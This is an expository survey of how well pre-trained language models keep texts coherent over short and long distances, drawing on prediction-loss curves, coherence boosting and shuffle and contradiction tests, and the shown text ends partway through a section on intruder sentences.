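# Local and long-range coherence in pre-trained language models

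## What pre-training is, and what it means for a text to be coherent

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, given the text before it. Pre-training is the stage in which the program learns those probabilities from a very large body of existing writing. Models with no other training can write sentences and paragraphs whose parts fit together. It is less clear whether they can keep longer texts coherent. On one view, they become less sensitive to whether two statements are consistent as the distance between the statements grows, and are not sensitive to it at all across separate conversations.

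In an invented example, a model writes a flawless paragraph introducing Mary, a strict vegetarian. Three pages later Mary orders a cheeseburger, and nothing in the story explains why. When the user asks about Mary in a new conversation, the model replies that there is no such person.

### Predicting the next token

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each position *n* in a text, a model assigns a probability to every token that might stand there, given the tokens before it:

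P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Everything to the right of the bar is the context, which is all the text that the user has supplied or the model has written so far. During pre-training, the model repeatedly makes this prediction on existing documents. Each time, the training program compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its predictions) to make that token slightly more probable.

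The usual score is the code length, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual token. A token with a probability of one half has a code length of 1 bit, and one with a probability of one in a thousand has about 10 bits. The probability of a document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its code length is the sum of theirs, and pre-training adjusts the model to reduce this sum. The sum has no separate term for consistency, so keeping track of a detail such as Mary's diet improves the score only where it makes a later token easier to predict.

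To write, the model picks a token from its distribution, adds it to the context and repeats the calculation. The paragraph about Mary therefore stays in the context for everything that follows, unless the story exceeds the maximum length the model can process. Three pages come to roughly 2,000 tokens, and many current models accept a hundred times that. The description of Mary was therefore still in the context when the model wrote about the cheeseburger, but it had too little effect on the model's predictions.

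The new conversation is a separate thread, meaning a single conversation or document with its own context that shares no text with any other. The same weights produce the predictions in both threads, but the story is only in the first thread's context.

### Pre-trained and post-trained models

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) separates models by what their training rewards. A pre-trained model (or base model) has learned only from text, and its probabilities estimate how such text continues. If a user types a question, the model may well continue with four more questions, because questions often come in lists.

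A post-trained model is a pre-trained model that has been trained further, usually to make it behave as an assistant. Some of this training is more text prediction, on example answers or specialised documents. Another widely used technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developers adjust the original model's weights so that its outputs earn higher predicted ratings. Hofweber and colleagues point out that the next-token probabilities then shift away from those the training text supports and towards those that earn a reward, and that raters can reward an answer for being helpful, concise or truthful.

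Post-training can also penalize answers that contradict themselves. Nearly all public assistants, including ChatGPT, are post-trained, so everyday experience with them is poor evidence about pre-training. Post-training may be the reason an assistant keeps a long story straight, or it may be partly why the assistant contradicts itself. The only way to tell is to test the pre-trained model itself, which most people never use.

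### Reinhart's three conditions

Coherence is broader than consistency. In 1980, the linguist Tanya Reinhart proposed that a text is coherent if and only if it meets three conditions, which *A Novel Computational Modeling Foundation for Automatic Coherence Assessment* (Maimon and Tsarfaty, 2025) explains with examples.

- Cohesion: formal links join the sentences. Either a sentence refers to something in an earlier one ("Dan is nice. Even Su likes him.") or a connective, stated or implied, relates the two, as "so" does between rain and staying indoors.
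- Consistency: each sentence is compatible with all the sentences before it, so that all of them can be true in a single world. A speaker who reports that his father is dead, and has for that reason decided to smoke a pipe, breaks this condition. The sentences link up perfectly well, but the dead do not make decisions.
- Relevance: each sentence bears on the topic of the text and its setting. A story about a chemical spill, in which a professor rushes the narrator to the emergency bath, breaks the condition if it goes on to mention that the professor is a great musician.

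The sentence about Mary's cheeseburger breaks only the consistency condition. Her name links it to what came before, and ordering food is relevant to the restaurant setting.

Consistency is also the condition that gets harder to meet as a text grows. A story of 300 sentences has 299 pairs of adjacent sentences but 44,850 pairs in all, and any of them can contain a contradiction. Checking every pair can still miss contradictions that involve more than two sentences. For example, any two of the sentences "Only two people came to dinner", "Ann came", "Ben came" and "Carl came" can be true together, but all four cannot.

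Practical measures of coherence are much narrower than this. Maimon and Tsarfaty train models on tasks that stand in for Reinhart's conditions. For consistency, the model decides whether one short text contradicts another, and the two texts average 20 and 10 tokens. The stories in their sentence-ordering task have five sentences and average 57 tokens. Doing well on texts this short is evidence of local coherence, between neighbouring sentences or within a short passage, but little evidence of long-range coherence, between parts of a text that are paragraphs or pages apart.

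Reinhart's scheme drew criticism early on. Giora (1985), in *Notes towards a Theory of Text Coherence*, argued that cohesion is neither necessary nor sufficient for coherence. She argues that a newspaper passage about how people make their own worlds, with Kafka's Prague and Nahum Gutman's Tel Aviv as instances, makes good sense without linking words or shared referents. Her example of cohesion without coherence runs roughly like this: Ronit is never home because she lives near school; school is the centre of the children's social life; Uri has missed a lot of school, and tennis too; Orit has stopped playing chess. Each step follows acceptably from the one before, but the passage as a whole is about nothing in particular. Giora concludes that coherence depends on whether the sentences together address some topic, not on whether each connects to the one before.

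This seems right about cohesion, but it does not address the consistency condition. It also describes fairly well what a writer would produce by attending only to the previous sentence or two.

### How far back human readers check

Psychologists of reading distinguish local coherence from global coherence, their term for the long-range kind, by what the reader still has in mind. According to the summary of the field in *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (de Langis, Öncel et al., 2025), readers establish local coherence by fitting new information to the text just before it, which is still in short-term memory, and global coherence by linking new information to relevant text that is no longer active there.

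In an influential 1978 model by Walter Kintsch and Teun van Dijk, readers hold only a few statements in working memory and search further back only when a new sentence fails to connect with those. Readers should then miss a contradiction with distant text if the neighbouring sentences fit together. Jason Albrecht and Edward O'Brien tested this in 1993 with the story of the vegetarian Mary, which Smith (2013) reprints in *Enhancing memory access for less-skilled readers*. Mary arrives at a restaurant to meet a friend. In one version she loves junk food, in another she has been a strict vegetarian for ten years and refuses anything fried, and a neutral version describes the decor. Six sentences of filler follow, in which the friend arrives and they chat and study the menu. Then Mary orders a cheeseburger and fries. The order fits the sentences just before it, but people took longer to read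 it when Mary was a vegetarian.

Albrecht and O'Brien timed whole sentences, which didn't rule out that readers notice the problem only at the end of a sentence. Stewart, Kidd and Haigh (2009), in *Early Sensitivity to Discourse-Level Anomalies*, showed readers stories one word at a time. In one story, a singer who is already at the centre of the stage moves to the centre of the stage. Readers slowed down on the words that conflicted with the earlier text, before the sentence ended.

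These results cover only short distances, since six sentences is about a paragraph, far less than three pages. Slower reading is also a crude sign that a reader has noticed a contradiction. Smith describes follow-up studies in which readers still slowed at the cheeseburger after the story had said that Mary no longer kept to her diet, and even when the vegetarian was her friend Joan. O'Brien and colleagues favour resonance as the explanation. Each new phrase automatically activates whatever in memory shares features with it, whether or not that information still applies. A slowdown can therefore reflect a clash of associations without any logical contradiction. The same doubt applies to any experiment that treats a model's surprise at a word as proof that the model has registered a contradiction.

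Readers who slow down at an inconsistency do not necessarily notice it. In *Validation of illustrated texts*, Frick and Schüler (2026) asked people to judge whether each sentence was consistent with everything before it. The texts averaged under 16 sentences, with about 70 words of unrelated background between the critical passage and the sentence that conflicted with it. Participants overlooked at least 40% of the inconsistencies in all three experiments. An earlier study, which they replicated, had found that readers missed nearly half of the inconsistencies in texts that reliably slowed them down. Human readers are a useful comparison for models, but a model that matched them would still miss many inconsistencies.

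### Four claims that can be tested separately

"Coherent locally but not at long range" bundles together several claims about models, and each calls for its own experiment.

| Claim | What an experimenter can do | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Distant text has little effect on prediction | Remove, shuffle or replace the distant text and measure the change in code length | Later tokens become much harder to predict |
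| Distant contradictions go unregistered | Present the same sentence after a passage that conflicts with it and after one that does not | The model's predictions or internal states clearly differ |
| Long output contradicts itself | Have the model write at length and count the conflicts between distant parts | Conflicts are rare, and no commoner in long texts than chance would suggest |
| Separate threads disagree | Put the same question in several fresh threads | The answers match |

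A model can pass the test of registering contradictions and still be likely to fail the test of writing without them. Suppose the early description of Mary makes "cheeseburger" far less probable every time she sits down to eat, but leaves a 2% chance of a meal with meat in it. The model has registered the conflict each time. But if the story contains 50 meals and each choice is an independent draw, the chance that Mary eats meat at least once is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

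A model might also write ten pages free of contradiction only because they are vague and say little definite about the characters. Another might rely heavily on distant text, but only to get names and spelling right. Deleting the early pages would then make its predictions worse, but changing Mary's diet would not affect them. A model's internal activations can also reflect a conflict that its answers fail to report. De Langis and colleagues found that the activations of post-trained models separated contradictory stories from sound ones much better than the models' ratings did.

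### Fading within a thread, and the edge between threads

The first three claims in the table are about a single context, where the effect of distance is a matter of degree. Every earlier token is available to the calculation, and its influence may be large or small. An experimenter can plot that influence against distance to see whether it falls, how steeply, and whether it falls faster for some kinds of information. It therefore makes sense to say that influence "weakens" with distance, but whether it does is an empirical question.

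No text passes from one thread to another, so a statement in one thread has no influence on predictions in the next, whether the user opens it a minute or a year later. This follows from how the system works and needs no experiment to confirm it. Some chat products save notes from earlier conversations and insert them into new ones. The notes are then ordinary text in the new context, and the two conversations are no longer strictly separate threads.

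We need experiments to measure how much threads agree despite having no contact with each other. They share the model's weights, so both can draw on whatever pre-training has fixed there. For example, both can give Paris as the capital of France. Mary, invented in one thread, left no trace in the weights, so the model's ignorance of her in the next is not evidence about its consistency. A fair test of cross-thread consistency uses questions that the weights could settle. Threads can still disagree on these questions because the model draws its answer from a distribution. If it gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" a probability of 0.3, two threads with exactly the same question will disagree 42% of the time.

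People can connect information across separate texts without this kind of boundary. In *Learning from texts*, Beker, Jolles and colleagues (2016) had 27 students read short texts about invented topics, such as a brown-furred animal that is hard to spot in snow. Some students had just read a separate text explaining that the fur turns white in winter. A comprehension question and a screen announcing the next text separated the two. Students read the puzzling sentence in 2.69 seconds on average if they had seen the explanation, and 2.90 seconds if the earlier text had left it out. The experiment made the connection easy by presenting related texts back to back with plenty of shared wording. Beker and colleagues expect such connections to become harder as the texts grow further apart in time, place or source, so for a human reader the gap between texts is another form of distance.

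## How much distant text changes a model's predictions

The claim about prediction is the easiest of the four to test, because it takes only real documents and a model's probabilities. The experimenter computes a token's code length twice, once with all the earlier text as context and once with only the last *k* tokens. The difference is how much the omitted text helped predict the token.

*Learning from Context* (2026) gives an invented example in which a chef mixed some dough and "put it in the". Suppose a model gives the next word a probability of 20% after the whole text and 5% after only "put it in the". The earlier words make the next word four times as probable, which lowers the model's loss on that word by log₂(0.20/0.05) = 2 bits. A second test keeps the earlier words but shuffles them. If the probability is then 10%, the presence of words like "chef" and "dough" accounts for one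 of the two bits, and their order accounts for the other.

Repeating this over many texts gives a curve. The mean code length after *K* tokens of context is

L(K) = −⟨log P(t_{K+1} | t₁, …, t_K)⟩

where the angle brackets stand for an average over many stretches of real text. If L(K) stops falling at some length, text further back than that does not help the model on average. Many studies report perplexity instead, which is the exponential of the mean code length, so the two rise and fall together.

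*Learning from Context* warns that when distant text is deleted, part of the measured gain from it can come from the abrupt start of the shortened text and the changed positions of its tokens. Shuffling avoids both problems because the length stays the same. A model trained on long contexts may also handle short ones badly. In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) found that cutting a model's context to 13 tokens raised its perplexity on news text by 25%. A similar model that another team had trained with a 13-token context from the start did only about 8% worse than one with unlimited context. The truncation test therefore tends to overstate the value of distant text, so its result is fairly safe when it shows that distant text matters little.

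### From 200 tokens to 2,000

Khandelwal and colleagues tested LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads words in order and carries forward a fixed-size summary. The models were trained only to predict text, either news articles or Wikipedia. Limiting the context to 150 tokens for news, or 250 for Wikipedia, raised perplexity by only about 1% compared with unlimited context.

Word order mattered over an even shorter range. Beyond the most recent 50 tokens, shuffling or reversing the words had no effect on the predictions, although replacing them with words from elsewhere in the training text made the predictions worse. Khandelwal and colleagues concluded that the models retained only rough information about the topic of the distant text. That would not be enough to track whether Mary eats meat, because "Mary eats no meat but Joan does" and "Joan eats no meat but Mary does" contain the same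 words.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which can draw directly on any earlier token in the context when predicting the next one. In *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?*, Sun, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested the Routing Transformer, a pre-trained model with 490 million parameters and a context of about 8,000 tokens. On books published before 1919, its perplexity stopped improving once it had about 2,000 tokens of context. Shuffling the text further back than that made its predictions very slightly better.

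Longer context improved some predictions even though the average stayed flat. About a tenth of the tokens tested had last appeared more than 2,000 tokens earlier, and these kept getting easier to predict as the context grew to 8,000 tokens. Predictions for fiction and continuous books improved up to about 5,000 tokens of context, further than those for textbooks and magazines. In another test, the model had to pick the true continuation of a passage from six candidates, each 128 tokens long, with the five wrong ones taken from random places in the same book. Context beyond 2,000 tokens didn't help with this task, and the model often chose a candidate that was obviously wrong.

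*What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?* (2021) measured what kind of information transformers trained on Wikipedia get from earlier text. Shuffling the words within each sentence of the mid-range and long-range context removed less than 15% of the usable information, and so did deleting every word except the nouns. The second result is especially relevant to consistency because deleting everything but the nouns also deletes every "not" and "never", yet most of the usable information remained.

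### Coherence boosting

A model might give distant text too little weight even though its calculation has access to it. Whitammer, Wang and Jojic (2021), in *Coherence boosting*, tested this by changing how they read off a model's predictions, with no further training. They ran the model once with the full context and once with only the last *k* tokens, then scored each candidate word *w* by combining the two:

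score(w) = P_full(w) × P_short(w)^α

When α is zero, this is the ordinary model. A negative α penalises words that are probable given the recent text alone, which makes words that depend on the older text relatively more probable.

Their main example is a short dialogue they wrote themselves. A speaker introduces herself as Natasha, a researcher on language models. The other speaker chats for a moment, then asks for her name again. She teases him for forgetting and begins, "My name is". They tested DialoGPT, a version of GPT-2 for conversation.

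With the full dialogue as context, the model's most probable next word was "Alex", at 1.9%, and the correct word, "Natasha", came second at 1.7%. With only the recent text, "Natasha" had a probability of 0.0042% and ranked 3,358th. The earlier introduction therefore made the name about 400 times as probable, reducing its surprisal by nearly 9 bits, but the model still gave other words about 98% of the probability.

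For this example, Whitammer and colleagues used exponents of 1.5 and −0.5, which multiplies each word's full-context probability by the square root of P_full/P_short. For "Natasha", the ratio is about 405 and its square root about 20, so the score is 0.017 × 20 = 0.34. Rescaling all the words' scores to add up to 1 gives "Natasha" 20.5%. "Alex", whose probability the earlier text raised much less, gets 2.2%.

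The example probably makes DialoGPT look worse than an ordinary pre-trained model would. DialoGPT separates the turns of a conversation with the marker that GPT-2 had learned as the end of a document. In GPT-2's training, the text before that marker was unrelated to the text after it, and Whitammer and colleagues say that this may have reduced the attention DialoGPT pays to earlier turns. But they found the same pattern in GPT-2 itself on web text. In a passage that contrasts ballad metre with common metre, boosting raised the probability of "metre" after "common" from 0.6% to 16.2%.

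A larger test used LAMBADA, a set of passages several sentences long in which the task is to guess the last word. People can reliably guess it after reading the whole passage, but not after reading only the last sentence. Boosting raised the accuracy of the 350-million-parameter GPT-2 from 57.3% to 73.5%. The smallest GPT-2, with 125 million parameters, did better with boosting than a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model did without it.

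Whitammer and colleagues chose α for each model on separate validation passages. The best value was about −0.6 for the smallest GPT-2 and −0.2 for the largest GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), so the larger model needed much less correction. They also tried boosting on 15 multiple-choice tasks, choosing a new α for each task.

| Model | Best α on LAMBADA | Mean accuracy on 15 tasks | With boosting |
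|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 125 million | −0.6 | 40.3% | 50.3% |
| GPT-2, 1.6 billion | −0.5 | 49.0% | 58.5% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | −0.2 | 59.6% | 66.7% |

The multiple-choice gains are weak evidence about the effect of distance, since most of those prompts are short. The "short context" in these tasks is the prompt without its main premise, sometimes just the word "Answer:", so boosting mostly corrects a bias towards answers that are common whatever the question. The LAMBADA results are better evidence, but LAMBADA includes only passages where the last sentence is not enough to predict the final word. A model that weights distant text correctly for ordinary writing could still underweight it on passages selected this way.

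Ordinary writing seems to need a smaller correction. Whitammer and colleagues had GPT-2 Large continue 5,000 web articles from their first sentences, for up to 200 tokens each. They counted "long-dependent" tokens, to which GPT-2 Large gives a probability of at least 20% with the full context but under 5% with only the previous 20 tokens. These made up 4.03% of the tokens in the human-written articles and 3.62% in the text the model generated with nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens, here those making up 95% of the total probability. Boosting with an α of just −0.05 or −0.1 raised the model's share to between 3.95% and 3.98%.

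So the model produced about a tenth fewer of these tokens than people did. The shortfall depended on the sampling method. At a sampling temperature of 0.9, which slightly sharpens the model's probabilities, the figure rose to 4.15%, above the human level, but the text also became repetitive more often. Because 20 tokens is only about one sentence, the count covers links between one sentence and another, a much shorter distance than Mary's three pages.

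This kind of correction still improves more recent models. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply it only where the full context and the last 32 tokens lead to clearly different predictions, and boost only the words that the full context favours. They tested it on questions about stories of at least 1,000 tokens, drawing five answers to each question and scoring them by word overlap with the correct ones. The mean score rose from 24.0 to 32.0 for Llama 3 8B and from 33.6 to 38.5 for Qwen2 7B. When only the best of the five answers counted, Qwen2's score rose just from 53.1 to 53.6. Qwen2 already gave the better answers some of the time without boosting, and boosting made them more frequent.

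### Code length still falls after thousands of characters

Newer models do not show the plateau that Sun and colleagues found. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026) computed L(K) for four models on tens of thousands of web pages. L(K) was still falling slowly at about 10,000 characters, or roughly 2,000 tokens, with no sign of levelling off. Three of the four curves nearly coincided beyond 1,000 characters.

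Of the four models, OLMo 2 1B was only pre-trained, while Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 8B had also gone through post-training. Scheibner and colleagues trained the fourth, which had 1.7 billion parameters, purely on text prediction and on at least a hundred times less data than the others. Its code lengths were higher and fell more slowly at long range, but they kept falling, so post-training can't be the source of the effect.

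The researchers controlled the fourth model's training, so they could also track how the curve changed during training. Predictions from short contexts were close to their final quality early on. Predictions from long contexts improved much more gradually, as the model learned to use dependencies over increasing distances. The difference is small, but it suggests that a model whose training stops early will be disproportionately weak at using distant text.

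A much larger training experiment points the same way. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, trained models on passages of 4,000 tokens and then continued with passages of 32,000. They scored them only on tokens that depend heavily on distant text. To find these, they used a separate reference model, Llama 3.1 8B, and kept a token if it met two conditions:

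- with the full context, the reference model's code length for it was under 2 nats, a probability above about 13.5%
- with only the nearby text, up to 4,000 tokens, the code length was more than 2 nats longer, so the distant text had made the token at least 7.4 times as probable

(A nat is the natural-logarithm unit of code length, about 1.44 bits.) The test documents were government reports. A model with 1.2 billion parameters kept getting better at predicting the selected tokens through about 100 billion tokens of long-passage training, with no clear sign of levelling off. All of this training was text prediction, so pre-training can strengthen the use of distant text if it includes enough long documents.

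Scheibner and colleagues found that as the context lengthened, code length kept falling on general web pages and Wikipedia but seemed to level off on poetry. They also found that a growing share of tokens became almost perfectly predictable. About half of the decline in the model's average uncertainty came from these tokens, and the other half came from slightly better predictions of the rest.

### Which tokens benefit

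*What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to 64,000 tokens, using six books and three models that accept more than 100,000. For one of the models, Yi-6B-200K, the mean code length fell from 2.105 nats with 2,000 tokens of context to 2.015 with 64,000, so 32 times as much context made the typical correct token about 9% more probable. The gain shrank with each doubling, from 0.027 nats for the first to 0.009 for the last.

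That small average combines many gains with many losses. When the context grew from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens, 52.6% of tokens became easier for Yi to predict and 43.7% became harder. Nouns and adjectives gained the most, while words like prepositions and pronouns were among those that gained the least. In words split into several tokens, the first token usually gained more than the rest, presumably because the rest are already easy to predict from the first, as with "Tro" in "Trocadero".

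Repetition strongly influenced the models' predictions. Hu and colleagues counted how often each five-token phrase occurred in the newly added text relative to the nearer text. The more the added text repeated a phrase, the more the phrase's last token tended to gain, with a rank correlation of 0.53 for Yi at the shortest context and 0.36 at the longest. They also found that longer contexts made the models more confident even about tokens they predicted wrongly, and suggest that this overconfidence may explain part of the fall in code length.

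Most individual predictions need little context. Vakilian and colleagues looked at tokens that a model predicted correctly and with a clear margin over the next most likely token, then searched for the shortest stretch of recent text that gave the same result. For 75–80% of them, the last 96 tokens or fewer were enough, even in documents of 6,000 to 7,000 tokens. They tested Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B and a post-trained version of Mistral 7B.

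This result depends on the choice of tokens, because excluding those the model predicted wrongly excludes many of the places where it may have missed something distant. It also covers only whether the top-ranked word stays the same. When Vakilian and colleagues required the whole probability distribution to stay close to the original, the models needed noticeably more context. The distribution matters for writing because a sampled token is often not the most probable one. The last 96 tokens might be enough to make "salad" the most probable word for Mary's order, while her diet, mentioned three pages earlier, determines whether "cheeseburger" has a probability of 0.1% or 10%.

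It is tempting to read the small average gains as a failure of the models, but a perfect predictor could show them too. *Lost in the Middle* (2023) cites a theorem by Vatsal Sharan and colleagues to this effect. If the past of a text carries only a limited amount of information about its future, extra context can bring only marginal improvements on average. The reasoning is short when the statistics of the text stay the same throughout. Call the total information *E*, and let L(∞) be the code length with unlimited context. For a perfect predictor, the gaps L(K) − L(∞) at all context lengths add up to *E*. They also never grow as *K* increases, so the first K + 1 of them are each at least as large as the last, and

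L(K) − L(∞) ≤ E / (K + 1)

If *E* were 1,000 bits, context beyond 10,000 tokens could reduce the loss by at most 0.1 bits per token, even for a predictor with perfect memory. A flat curve is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores distant text. Coherence boosting gives stronger evidence that models underuse distant text, because giving that text more weight improves the same model's predictions.

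### Topic, style and facts

A falling curve shows that distant text helps prediction, but the text could help in several ways, such as by giving the model a better idea of what kind of document it is reading.

More context can improve predictions even when no word depends on any other once the type of document is known. In an invented language with two words, "whisk" and "verdict", half of all documents are recipes, in which each word is "whisk" with probability 0.9, and half are court reports, in which each word is "verdict" with probability 0.9. Within a document, the words are independent draws. With no context, a perfect predictor needs 1 bit per word. One word of context is good evidence of the type of document, and lowers the average to 0.68 bits. After two words the average is 0.59, and with enough context it approaches 0.47. Shuffling the context would not change the predictions,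 and nothing in the language could count as a contradiction.

Scheibner and colleagues favor the interpretation that characters nearly 10,000 positions apart depend on each other directly, because if these dependencies had a maximum length, L(K) would be flat beyond it. They also consider the possibility that all parts of a document depend on something they share, such as its topic, which the model estimates more precisely as it reads. They point out that, because L(K) keeps falling, this explanation would require the words to be very predictable once the shared property is known, with less than half a bit of uncertainty per character.

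De Giuli (2026), in *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model*, develops a version of the alternative and fits it to these same curves. Each document has hidden settings η, which determine the grammar rules it uses, and given those settings every sentence is independent of every other. The uncertainty about the next token then has two parts:

H(next | past) = H(next | past, η) + I(η; next | past)

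The first part is the uncertainty that would remain if a reader already knew the settings. The second is the information the next token would still add about the settings, which shrinks as the preceding text grows longer. De Giuli assumes that the second part causes nearly all of the slow decline.

The fit is very good for most of the curves. It is worse for Llama and Qwen, whose code lengths keep falling over the last fivefold increase in context while the theoretical curves level off. De Giuli read the data off the published plots and adjusted some of the fits by hand, and a flexible formula can match a smooth curve even if the theory behind it is wrong. Still, a model of text with no links between particular sentences reproduces most of the decline in code length. One of the hidden settings could be a fact about Mary, but the fit does not require it.

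These curves would look the same whether a model remembered Mary's diet perfectly or forgot it entirely. Suppose that a 4,000-token story has ten places where her diet bears on the next word, and that knowing it lowers the loss by 3 bits each time. The total is 30 bits, or an average of 0.0075 bits per token. De Giuli puts the noise in the published curves at about 0.02 bits per character, or around 0.1 bits per token, which is more than ten times as large.

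Detecting that kind of knowledge requires changing one distant detail and leaving everything else alone. Sun and colleagues did this once, with a chapter heading in the novel *Keith of the Border*, where "Chapter V" comes about 2,300 tokens after "Chapter IV". When they changed the earlier heading to "Chapter V" as well, the code length of the later "V" rose by more than 10 nats, which makes it at least 20,000 times less probable. A single distant token can evidently change a prediction greatly, even though the same Routing Transformer's average predictions hardly changed when they shuffled everything at that distance. Chapter numbers are an easy case, though, because they follow the same sequence in thousands of other books, whereas the model can learn what Mary eats only from her story.

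## Whether models notice disorder and contradiction

The chapter-heading experiment changed only one detail of the book. In most tests of coherence, researchers similarly damage a text on purpose, then check whether a model assigns the damaged version a lower probability than the original. The easiest way to damage a text automatically is to shuffle its sentences.

### The shuffle test

Regina Barzilay and Mirella Lapata introduced the shuffle test in 2008. A program receives a document and a copy with the sentences shuffled, and has to identify the original. For years, researchers trained programs specifically for this task. In *Can Transformer Models Measure Coherence In Text?* (2021), Laban, Dai and colleagues did the same with RoBERTa, a model pre-trained to fill in missing words, and it reached 97.8% accuracy on Wall Street Journal articles. They argued that this score is weak evidence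 that a model can judge coherence, because a model trained on shuffled text can learn to detect signs of shuffling.

They proposed using models that have had no training on shuffled text. A language model can compute the code length of the original and shuffled versions, and the one with the longer code counts as the shuffled one. GPT-2 medium, a purely pre-trained model, was right 92.9% of the time on average across news articles, US bills and Reddit posts, each cut to at most 20 sentences. Accuracy varied erratically with model size. On the news articles, the smallest GPT-2 scored 47.2%, slightly worse than guessing, while GPT-2 medium scored 91.2% and GPT-2 large scored 73.2%.

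A model can pass this test by looking at neighbouring sentences alone. Take an invented story:

1. Mary arrived early at the restaurant.
2. A waiter showed her to a table by the window.
3. She read the menu twice while she waited for Joan.
4. Joan came in, shaking the rain off her umbrella.
5. They both ordered soup.
6. It arrived cold, and they sent it back.

A shuffle might give the order 5, 2, 6, 1, 4, 3. In the first three sentences, both order soup, a waiter shows "her" to a table, and "it" arrives cold. No sentence follows the one it followed in the original, so a model that used only the previous sentence as context would have five chances to detect the shuffle.

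### Shuffling blocks of sentences

Laban and colleagues made the test harder by shuffling blocks of *k* consecutive sentences while keeping the order within each block. With *k* = 3, the story about Mary has two blocks, so the only possible shuffle swaps them, giving 4, 5, 6, 1, 2, 3. In the shuffled story, Joan comes in, they both order soup, and they send it back. Then Mary arrives early, sits down and reads the menu while she waits for Joan.

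Four of the five joins between sentences are now the same as in the original. The clearest sign of trouble is that Mary ends up waiting for someone who came in five sentences earlier. A model that remembered only the previous sentence would miss this. For such a model, the probability of a text is the probability of its opening sentence times the probability of each later sentence given the one before it. Most of these factors appear in both versions and cancel, leaving

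P(original) / P(shuffled) = [P(s₁) × P(s₄ | s₃)] / [P(s₄) × P(s₁ | s₆)]

where P(s₁) and P(s₄) are the probabilities of those sentences as openings. The model's choice depends on which sentence makes the better opening and on the single join that differs.

The percentages below show how often people and GPT-2 medium identified the original.

| Sentences per block | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
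| People, news | 97.5 | 94.5 | 93.0 | 96.0 | 94.0 |
| GPT-2 medium, news | 95.3 | 91.4 | 89.5 | 87.4 | 85.3 |
| GPT-2 medium, bills | 98.7 | 98.0 | 96.9 | 95.9 | 94.5 |
| GPT-2 medium, Reddit | 89.5 | 76.9 | 66.1 | 59.1 | 53.8 |
| GPT-2 medium, average | 94.5 | 88.8 | 84.2 | 80.8 | 77.9 |

Laban and colleagues emphasise that the model's average fell from 94% to 78% while people stayed near 95%. But the people, some of the researchers and a hired proofreader, saw only news articles, on which the model fell to 85.3%, about nine points below the human score. The model's score fell much more on Reddit posts, but no people were scored on those, so it is unclear how many of the posts also read acceptably in the wrong order.

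Shuffling larger blocks also breaks fewer joins between sentences, which makes the test harder for a model that uses only local clues. A 20-sentence article has 19 joins. Shuffling single sentences breaks nearly all of them, whereas shuffling four blocks of five breaks at most three. Suppose each broken join adds a random amount to the code length, with the same average and spread. The total increase is proportional to the number of broken joins, *n*, but its random variation is proportional only to √n, so going from 19 to three weakens the evidence by a factor of √(19/3), or about 2.5. A model that used only the previous sentence and scored 95.3% on single sentences would then score about 75% on blocks of five.

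GPT-2 medium did better than that, so its decline isn't good evidence of a weakness at long range. The gap between the model and people is better evidence, because the model made less use of the clues in the articles. Those clues were enough for people to get 94% right, although they took about 40% longer over the larger blocks. However, 20 sentences is only about a page.

### Which kinds of damage raise a model's surprise

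A shuffled text differs from the original in many ways. In *Is Incoherence Surprising?*, Beyer, Loáiciga and Schlangen (2021) tried to test these differences separately, using the smallest GPT-2 and the conversational model DialoGPT. They counted how often a model assigned higher surprisal per token to the damaged version than to the original, so guessing would score 50%.

GPT-2 scored 86% when whole five-sentence stories were shuffled. When only the first four sentences were shuffled and surprise was measured on the last sentence alone, its score fell to 50%. The same change lowered its score on dialogues from 96% to 72%. In the stories, the order of the earlier sentences had no consistent effect on how well GPT-2 predicted the last one. This is partly because some shuffled stories still led naturally to the last sentence. The result also fits the finding by Khandelwal and colleagues that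 older models used distant words but not their order.

More specific changes gave mixed results:

- Given a sensible and an implausible ending to the same story, GPT-2 found the implausible one more surprising 61% of the time.
- Swapping one connective for another, such as "however" for "since", raised GPT-2's surprise at the following words about 85% of the time when the original connective expressed time. For "as" in the sense of "because", the figure was 52%.
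- Repeating a full noun phrase where the original had a pronoun made little consistent difference, with GPT-2 scores between 42% and 56%.

Contradiction was tested only on DialoGPT. In one pair of statements, a speaker says they have been a nurse since the start of the year, then says "i am a kindergarten teacher". The second statement should be more surprising to the model when it comes from the same speaker than when it follows a marker for a change of speaker. This was true for 59% of 4,041 pairs. Some pairs don't conflict; for example, a kindergarten teacher can use nursing skills as a volunteer. The marker also starts a new turn, so it changes more than the speaker. Still, the statements are adjacent, so distance can't explain the low score.

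Newer models respond more clearly to broken links, but they can also be misled in a specific way. *When Context Misleads* (Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, most of them only pre-trained, on short Dutch stories. The models included several Dutch versions of GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. In one story, Megan eats a yellow pear, and the next morning she "again" eats an apple. The word "again" requires her to have eaten an apple before. The models gave "apple" a lower probability in this story than in a version where she had eaten one the day before.

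But the surprise was smaller if the story had also mentioned that Megan did *not* eat a green apple. This detail does not justify "again" and only adds the word "apple" to the context. Eye-tracking studies have found that human readers are misled in the same way. This is the reverse of the clash of associations that O'Brien's resonance account predicts, because here a matching word makes an incoherent text seem coherent.

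### Finding a sentence that does not belong

*Evaluating Document Coherence Modeling* (Shen, Mistica and colleagues, 2021) replaced one sentence in each text with an intruder from a similar document, whereas shuffling keeps all the original sentences. The texts were Wikipedia introductions and the openings of CNN news stories, three to eight sentences long. Some of the altered texts contradict themselves outright, such as one in which a painter born in 1954 attends art school from 1947.

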